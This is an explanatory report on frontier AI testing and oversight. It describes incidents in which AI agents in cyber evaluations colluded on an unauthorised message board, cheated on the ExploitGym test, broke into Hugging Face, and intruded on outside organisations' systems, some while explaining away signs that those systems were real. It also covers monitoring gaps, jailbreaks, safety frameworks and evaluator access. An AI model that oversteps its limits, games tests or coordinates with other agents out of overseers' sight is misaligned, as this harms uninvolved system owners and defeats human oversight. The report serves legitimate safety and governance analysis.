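While trying to pass a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, OpenAI agents that should have been working separately set up an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages on it, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). They also broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for answers. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board.

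OpenAI missed several chances to prevent the break-in. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped, according to OpenAI's technical report. The agents' activity brought down an internal service on 4 July. OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

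The incident also undermined the test as a measurement. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents found a general way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours. Because the agents pooled their work, a success in one run couldn't show what a single agent can do, and the usual error bars, which assume independent attempts, would be wrong.

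OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. All three incidents involved environments from Irregular, an Israeli company that builds and runs AI tests. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. In one case, software that Claude published ran on 15 outside systems. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed the intrusion.

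In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its original search had missed and which had gone unnoticed for at least six months. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious. A letter from US Rep. Casar's office had already criticised Anthropic for taking about three months to discover an incident from April.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure, because the models had been working from false information about their environment. By September, it had concluded that some of the models had also explained away considerable evidence that the systems were real, and had been willing to cause harm to finish their task. Anthropic wrote that its checks before release "did not warn us" of a problem this serious. This is direct evidence that the checks had poor external validity, because they had never included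 a cyber exercise that gave mixed signs of being simulated or real and could not be solved within its limits.

The fault in Irregular's environments also affected Google and Meta. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* says that Google's model stopped each time it detected that it had entered a real system. Google hadn't thought the events warranted public disclosure, but acknowledged them to The Wall Street Journal in September. TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* reports that Irregular had told all the affected developers in late July. Haber.ba's *AI se oteo kontroli* reports that Meta said in August that its case involved neither an escape from an isolated environment nor a sophisticated attack. When several developers rely on one supplier, a single mistake can make all their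 tests unsafe and could distort all their results in the same way.

AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, to match the conditions of a capable human attacker. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35. These proportions are poor estimates of how often the models would behave this way, because some agents found and reused what earlier ones had left online. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering the problem on 28 July and found no evidence of real-world harm. In the most serious case, however, avoiding harm depended on the maintainer of a public software project, who spotted malicious code and refused to accept it.

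### What the testers changed

Anthropic paused its cyber evaluations and some of its higher-risk training. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules for its own cyber tests and for outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Under these rules, testers should isolate the environment from the internet unless the test requires access, check the isolation before every test, confirm that the task has a solution, and use live monitoring that can end a run. Prompts should state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that the model has no access may be false.

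OpenAI now monitors the reasoning of its more capable models in all training and tests that involve tools. It expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm. AISI is adding live monitoring and tighter network controls, and will check that tasks can be solved by the intended route. Google changed its testing process with Irregular, which says it has fixed the faults and is working on best practices for the field.

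Giving a model clear limits makes a test safer but also changes what the test measures. A model that obeys stated limits may still overstep them when a customer forgets to mention them. Evaluators therefore need to test separately what models do without such instructions, and a simulation is the obvious place to do so.

In one of Anthropic's simulations based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that they believed, correctly, that the environment was fake. Anthropic therefore can't tell how far the result applies to real systems. It also doesn't know how often the conditions that provoke this behaviour occur in practice, so the simulation is better for comparing models than for predicting how often customers will encounter the problem.

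### Checking predictions after release

The roundtable participants at Bletchley Park called for continuous evaluation. Testing after release lets developers check whether their predictions were right. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI checked their predictions against about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

To predict how a new model will behave, some researchers take a random sample of conversations with an earlier model, each ending with a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. A language model then counts the misbehaviour in those replies. After release, the researchers count the same kinds of misbehaviour in real conversations with the new model and compare the two figures.

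The method was good at predicting large changes. When the rate of some misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time, and 92% of the time for disallowed content, such as sexual material. Using OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, which covers only disallowed content, gave the correct direction 54% of the time, little better than chance. Small changes were harder to predict. For GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

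The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of this error to differences between their test environment and the real product, and they may be able to fix those differences.

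A sample of past conversations can easily miss rare failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of one million has less than a 10% chance of containing it. Past conversations also can't show how people will use an ability that earlier models didn't have. Developers can therefore use these data to measure common failures, but they still need stress tests for rare and severe ones.

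Outsiders don't have OpenAI's private records, but they can use the public WildChat collection. Its conversations date from 2023 and 2024, and predictions based on them were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat predictions are accurate enough to show roughly which failures are common, at least for chatbots.

Incident reports can reveal problems that a random sample would miss. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to record incidents systematically and investigate the causes of the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. But the number of reports is a poor measure of safety, because it depends on how hard companies look and what they choose to disclose. Incidents are most useful when they lead to new tests. Anthropic now runs its simulations before every release, although they will mainly detect problems that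 resemble earlier ones.

### How realistic a test should be

Testing an unreleased model on live systems is the most realistic method, but Williams and colleagues point out that the model could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. They tried a safer alternative using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with a coding agent. A language model simulated the tools and systems the agent would normally use, drawing on the original record, a copy of the code, past responses from the same tools and read-only access to some services.

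Another model then had to pick the real record from pairs containing one real and one simulated record. It chose the simulated record 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the extra help, it chose the simulated record only 11.6% of the time. The approach requires detailed records of earlier work, so it is less useful for a cyberattack on an unfamiliar network, where no records exist. A more capable model might also notice differences that this one missed.

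Simulations of this quality make it hard to justify live tests of how models tend to behave. Live access is easier to justify in capability tests, because real attackers have the internet and a model without it may score too low. But evaluators can load the test environment in advance with much of what an attacker would download. AISI already used tighter network controls in its other evaluations, and it expects similar controls in its simulated networks to preserve most of the realism.

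The owners of the systems the agents reached in 2026 had not agreed to take part in a test. A live test is easier to defend when a sealed one can't answer the question and the owners have given permission. Sealed tests carry some risk too, since, according to Axios, labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside them. Sealed tests also need real-time monitoring and someone with the authority to stop them.

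## From test result to release decision

Someone has to decide how worrying a test result must be before the developer acts on it, and what the developer should then do. Developers of frontier models publish these decisions in safety frameworks, which are policies for handling the most severe risks.

### Five steps from a score to a decision

Before testing, the developer sets a threshold, a level of capability or risk at which it promises to act. It then runs tests meant to give a warning before the model reaches that level, which leaves a safety margin. The results are rarely conclusive, so someone has to judge whether the model has reached the threshold. If it has, the developer responds, for example by adding safeguards or delaying the release. Someone then checks that the developer did so and that the response worked. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute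 described this to NPR as a cycle of testing, fixing and testing again.

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can take over a simulated hospital network in at least half of its attempts. A new model succeeds in three of ten attempts. That is below the threshold, but with so few attempts the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. A cautious developer adds the safeguards anyway, because it can't undo an attack. This will sometimes restrict a harmless model, but the developer can lift the restriction later.

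The margin also has to cover improvements after the test, such as better tools or further training. An early version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a buffer for sixfold growth in the scale of training. After a year, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, and that it couldn't confidently predict one with its methods. Some tests had also left out basic elicitation techniques, although Anthropic thought it unlikely that they had seriously underestimated the model's capabilities.

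OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes a simpler margin. The company plans as though each new model could reach "High" cyber capability. A model at that level can break into well-defended systems through previously unknown flaws, or give real help with stealthy attacks on companies and industrial sites.

### Why most thresholds describe capabilities

A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as taking over a well-defended network without help. A risk threshold sets a limit on expected harm, such as a 1% chance per year that the model contributes to an attack that kills 1,000 people. Risk is closer to what the public cares about, because it also depends on safeguards and on how many people would try to cause harm.

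Developers nonetheless prefer capability thresholds, mainly because they can test for a capability before release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that every policy it studied used such thresholds. To estimate the risk of an attack, a developer would have to know how many groups will attempt one, how often they will get past the safeguards, and how often they will then succeed. If each of these three estimates could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, a risk estimated at 1% a year could actually be between 0.04% and 27%.

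The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* explains that assessments typically have two stages. The developer first asks whether a model has reached a capability threshold, and then whether the risk that remains after protections is low enough, though this second test seldom has a numerical threshold.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparison of AI companies by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, criticises some frameworks for lacking quantitative thresholds and a clear statement of who decides. It recommends that Anthropic adopt quantitative thresholds tied to risk. Given the large uncertainties described above, such a threshold could seem more precise than it is. But it would force developers to publish the guesses behind it, which outsiders could challenge.

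### Who sets the thresholds

Companies wrote the first thresholds themselves. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the successor to the Bletchley Park summit, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks with thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it. If they couldn't keep a model's risks below those thresholds, they would not develop or deploy it. The companies would still set the thresholds themselves, but they agreed to seek advice, including from their governments where appropriate.

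Google DeepMind published its own framework the same month. It calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and pairs them with early-warning tests. By March 2026, 11 companies had followed Anthropic's example, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI. The analysis adds that the frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

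*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the safety frameworks of twelve developers and found many commitments too vague for readers to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept them. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every point would score 54%, three times the median.

### How OpenAI judged Astra

OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra is an unusually well-documented example. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

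- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

In early August 2026, before Astra's release, internal tests showed large gains. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

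OpenAI acted on the doubt alone, pausing internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security rules, tightening access to networks and tools, and starting to monitor the model's reasoning whenever it worked as an agent. It also said that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test the model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the Hugging Face break-in, in which Astra played no part, had made the work more urgent. The company paused some frontier training for two weeks and delayed a large training run for future versions of Astra until 28 August.

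On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra as the first model at the Critical level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws new to the researchers. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the computer, and combined several flaws in an operating system to gain full control.

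This evidence is strong, but it doesn't match the threshold exactly. The examples cover browser software and an operating system, while the definition refers to "many" critical systems without giving a number. OpenAI's summary describes Astra as working "without a person guiding each step", which is weaker than working with no human intervention. The company therefore had to use its judgement, and if it erred, it was on the side of caution.

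Reaching the Critical level did not block the release, but it required OpenAI to protect against both criminal use of the model and unauthorised actions by the model itself. In a set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters and account monitoring still have to catch the requests that Astra does not refuse. In simulations based on the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test behind the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Astra's result is more reassuring if the number of runs was large.

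OpenAI concluded that the safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. It planned to limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first, then extend access to more people who defend computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards could also interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. OpenAI wrote the threshold, judged the evidence, chose the safeguards and decided they were good enough.

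### How Anthropic judged Opus 5.5

Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The policy defines the two thresholds as follows.

| | CB-1: non-novel weapons | CB-2: novel weapons |
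|---|---|---|
| Who gets significant help | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | More capable groups, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support |
| Possible harm | Catastrophic damage | Damage far beyond that of COVID-19 |
| Anthropic's own plan | Keep its existing protections or better, including filters, vetted access and work to find jailbreaks | Apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of use; advise policymakers on the most worrying paths to a weapon |
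| Recommendation for the industry | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe | The same for well-resourced groups, probably with security against theft by states |

Anthropic revised the CB-2 threshold in May 2026 to reflect the threat more closely, so it may not have applied this exact wording to Opus 5.5.

Neither definition specifies how much help counts as "significant". For CB-1, researchers can at least run trials with beginners, such as the one in Cambridge, Massachusetts. A comparable trial for CB-2 would require expert teams to work towards a weapon worse than any known disease, which nobody could responsibly run. Evaluators have to rely on substitutes such as expert opinion and tests of harmless tasks. A finding that a model has not reached CB-2 is therefore a very uncertain judgement.

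Under the February text, crossing CB-2 would also change less than the definition suggests. Anthropic would widen its protections, but it has not promised to achieve state-proof security by itself. One advantage of these smaller consequences is that they give a company less reason to avoid declaring a dangerous capability.

### What Anthropic changed about pausing

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". Readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put those measures in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that language.

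Anthropic's main reason was that if it paused while less careful companies continued, they would set the pace of development and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Williams and Freund also report the argument that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold.

On 10 February, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher, but said that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced that threshold with a higher one, which a model would cross if it could compress two years of AI progress into one.

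Version 3.0 keeps a promise to delay in two situations, both of which apply only to models at or near this higher level:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have good safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

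Anthropic has not promised to delay in the situation it worries about most, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless.

The old promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote already allowed Anthropic to relax its protections if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that its promise was binding. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, regarded the new version as the end of hard barriers to release, though he preferred that Anthropic break its promise openly rather than silently. The Future of Life Institute asked Anthropic to reverse the change. Williams and Freund were also critical at first, but came to see more value in the regular risk reports that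 Anthropic introduced in exchange, which have to explain why the company considers the risks of its models justified.

Anthropic remains the main judge of its own compliance. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, and an annual outside review covers only procedure. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the assessment if the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that competitors already pose.

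Anthropic also sets itself non-binding public safety goals. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met one in October 2026, nearly three months early, by building an automated system to look for jailbreaks. Anthropic chose the goal and also wrote the comparison that showed it had succeeded.

Later revisions did not restore the old commitment, at least through May. Version 3.1, from April, clarified that Anthropic can still pause whenever it chooses. Version 3.2 let the Trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 changed the CB-2 threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

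In November 2026, Anthropic used this freedom. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argued that developers' choices largely determine how risky AI becomes. The company postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that it also paused the general release of new advanced models. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said that no incident had prompted the delay. A company can evidently pause without having promised to, but because no threshold triggered this pause, outsiders have no agreed test of when it should end.

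### Whether companies act on outside findings

With Astra and Opus 5.5, developers responded to their own assessments. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three colleagues published on 18 November 2026, examines how companies respond when someone else finds a problem. The researchers collected reports from government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, then narrowed the findings in stages.

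| What the researchers counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 | 449 |
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse test findings about an identifiable model or developer, where developers' own frameworks suggest a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Findings that met criteria for significant risk, which the researchers had set in advance | 179 |
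| Significant-risk findings without a specific and proportionate public response | 154 (86.0%) |

The study counted a measure as a response only if the company documented it publicly and explicitly attributed it to the finding. The measure had to be specific, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The study also found that policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some way, but only one case led to binding action.

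The study shows that companies documented responses to 25 of the 179 findings, or 14%. They may also have dealt with some of the other 154 (86%), but the study doesn't establish how many. A company may have fixed a flaw without announcing it, perhaps because describing the new safeguard would help attackers. It may have announced the fix without crediting the tester, or described it too generally to count. Even a documented response doesn't prove that the problem is gone, since a new safeguard can fail.

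When a company keeps a fix secret, a hospital that depends on the model can't tell whether a published weakness still exists, and other testers can't learn which fixes work. Casper and colleagues compare evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend formal procedures for responding to findings and following them up.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes one such procedure. The company would document what it had changed and why, and submit this to an independent verifier and to the body that oversees the verifier. The verifier would then retest the system in the settings where people use it, and check that the correction hadn't caused related problems. The company would receive the full findings, while the public would get a statement of the result, its scope and its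 limitations, so that sensitive details could stay confidential.

### GPT-5.5 and the last word

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 without this last check. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model's cyber skills and its safeguards before release. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that external testers had confirmed that the final version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. The institute could not verify the final configuration itself.

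None of this proves that GPT-5.5 was unsafe, since OpenAI's fix may have worked and the company could also monitor requests and ban suspicious accounts. But a model that resists every known jailbreak may still be vulnerable to a new one, and the institute had just shown that it could find one within a day. Anthropic, by contrast, withheld Claude Mythos Preview, which had similar or slightly better cyber skills, from the general public. Neither decision followed automatically from the test results, and nobody outside the two companies had the power to change either one.

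There are good reasons to leave such decisions with developers. They know their models and safeguards best, and they can act quickly, as OpenAI did when it restricted work on Astra within a day of its first conclusion. Outside reviewers are still scarce. In February 2026, Anthropic described its plans for external review as an experiment because no well-established organisations or procedures existed. A regulator would also face the same vague thresholds and uncertain tests as the companies. It might refuse releases too often, since the public would blame it for an attack but hardly notice the flaws that defenders missed for lack of a better model. A veto in one country also wouldn't stop developers elsewhere.

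One argument for an outside veto is that a developer earns money from a release, while most of the harm from a bad decision falls on other people. A veto would also address the problem that led Anthropic to drop its pause commitment, because a rule that applies to every company doesn't put the careful ones at a disadvantage. Anthropic's policy states that third parties would ideally decide which safety arguments are adequate. In November, Amodei went further and proposed that regulators should be able to block the training, internal use and commercial release of models with unacceptable risks. He has a commercial interest in rules that also slow his rivals, but this doesn't make the argument wrong.

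Most of the arguments for letting developers decide support giving them the first decision, not the only one. With an outside veto, a company could still stop a release as quickly as before, but it could no longer approve one alone. The shortage of qualified reviewers is a more serious obstacle, because a regulator that can't test a model in time must either delay every release or approve models it hasn't checked. A veto should therefore start with the few models that reach the highest thresholds, and the regulator needs access to the version the public will use. For GPT-5.5, the institute that found the jailbreak would have needed only a much smaller power, the right to test the final safeguards before release.

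## Who runs the tests, with what access and whose money

Outside evaluators, like the AI Security Institute in the case of GPT-5.5, depend on developers for models and information, and developers sometimes also control what evaluators may publish. A developer that tests its own model has all the access it needs, but it earns more if the model does well.

### Four kinds of evaluator

| Evaluator | Main strength | Access | Pressure on its judgement | Freedom to publish |
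|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows how it built the model | Complete | Profits from a release | Chooses what to disclose |
| Government institute | Can use secret knowledge about weapons and attacks | Mostly what developers volunteer | Depends on ministers and on developers' goodwill | Keeps some tests and results secret |
| Paid contractor | Specialises in a type of test | What its contract covers | Wants the next contract | What its client allows |
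| Donation-funded group | Can study questions that no client would pay for | What developers volunteer | Depends on donors and on future access | Writes its own conclusions but may have to accept redactions |

Only the developer can test a model at every stage of training, so outside tests cannot replace its own. But Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence, warned at a 2024 workshop that the results of developers' own tests can be biased and hard to generalise (Freedom to Tinker, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)*, 2024). The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents developers, lists benefits of third-party assessments, such as confirming safety claims and adding expertise. However, it recommends them only "where appropriate", which in practice leaves the choice to the developer.

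Government institutes have nothing to sell, but politics can limit their work. For example, the White House reportedly asked companies to withhold new models from British testers.

Paid contractors have the most obvious conflict of interest. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, compares them with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and if an agency's employee refused to give the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. Scholl is criticizing a proposed market of government-licensed auditors, in which AI developers would choose who certifies them. The comparison is weaker for a company such as Irregular, which builds tests for developers but doesn't certify their models.

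METR relies mainly on donations. It names several large foundations and the UK's AI Security Institute among its funders, and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It has not accepted money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It accepts free tokens from developers, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that it uses them for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. METR therefore has enough money and computing power, but its donors cannot give it access to unreleased models.

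### From the public product to the company's records

What evaluators can find out depends on what they can see.

| Access | What the evaluator gets | What it can investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Public use | The released product with its safeguards | What an ordinary user or attacker can get from it |
| Special versions | Unreleased models, models without safeguards, or a model's private reasoning | What the model can do at its best, and what it might do after release |
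| Inside the model | Weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and checkpoints (copies saved during training) | How behaviour changed during training, and whether more training would bring out hidden abilities |
| Company records | Source code, training data and monitoring logs | What the model did inside the company, and whether anyone would have noticed |
| Staff | Interviews and internal messages | What the records leave out, and whether the company follows its own rules |

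Researchers can do serious work on models that are already in public use. At the 2024 workshop, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind described attacks that made a model reveal personal information from its training data. Many speakers called for "safe harbours", legal and technical protections for third parties who do this kind of research.

Some questions require much more access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk that AI agents working inside AI companies would act against their developers' wishes. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the assessment, including the models' unedited reasoning. The EU has considered going further in its own inspections. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), draft rules would let the European Commission demand access to weights, hosting infrastructure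 and anything a provider's own employees can see.

More access also creates more opportunities for theft. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security institute, compares tiers of access with their security risks in a paper that Google supported. In 2026, attackers stole one of METR's keys for using public models, and they later probed its systems. METR believes they did not reach any sensitive information.

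### What the AI Evaluator Forum asks for

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems and staff. Six days later, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets five conditions:

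- Evaluators should keep full editorial control and disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest. Frontier companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make rewards depend on the findings.
- Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and be able to speak directly to the company's board. Companies may redact only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security, and only within a limited time.
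- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators' funding should be secure enough to survive such findings.
- Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who assess similar risks, apart from sensitive data about customers and other third parties. This includes private conversations with staff.

Several signatories work for organisations that would benefit from such access. The condition on redaction also has a large loophole, because a developer can call almost any detail of its training methods critical intellectual property.

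The letter names AEF-1, the Forum's standard for third-party evaluations, as an example of such terms. Its early adopters include METR, Transluce and the biosecurity group SecureBio. Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes its main conditions on independence in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. Under Section 2.2, the tested company must not have exercised "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. Under Section 2.4, the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. Evaluators complete a checklist that covers, for example, whether any staff on the evaluation also work for the tested company or a direct competitor.

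### Three weeks inside OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research tried embedded evaluation at OpenAI before the Forum published its letter. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher from each organisation examined the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site, and they worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

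The evaluators found several new weaknesses. OpenAI said it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended, and OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from that summary. METR and Redwood could independently disclose redactions in some earlier evaluations but not in this one, so readers can't judge how much is missing. Both groups said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

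These terms suited a company looking for weaknesses in its defences, but they were much less useful to outsiders who wanted to know how good those defences were. They also would not have met the Forum's condition on transparency.

### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

METR negotiated better publication terms at Anthropic, where it investigated from 12 August to 29 October whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR received data on training, computing power and the results of unreleased models. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR interviewed about 15 employees but did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or to the unreleased models themselves.

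METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast on this index since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval understates the uncertainty. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. METR judged overall that the rate had roughly doubled, but that the true factor could be from 1.3 to 3. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI. It gave little weight to informal polls in which employees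 estimated that Anthropic's latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, because they had answered with little effort and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

Readers can't examine most of the reasoning behind these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR had kept the right to disclose the existence of redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, unlike readers of the OpenAI summary.

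But the missing evidence matters a great deal. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Another team with the same data might have reached a noticeably different figure. METR acknowledged that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. In its risk report on four developers earlier in the year, METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted.

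METR disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR accepted that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

It is also hard to say which result Anthropic would have preferred. The company was preparing to go public, and evidence of rapid progress might attract investors but worry people who care about safety.

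### What OpenAI offered in November

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations and linked the agreements to the voluntary White House Accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describe the organisations' tasks and terms.

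| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR chooses its priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, still needs agreement |
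| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for 2027; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

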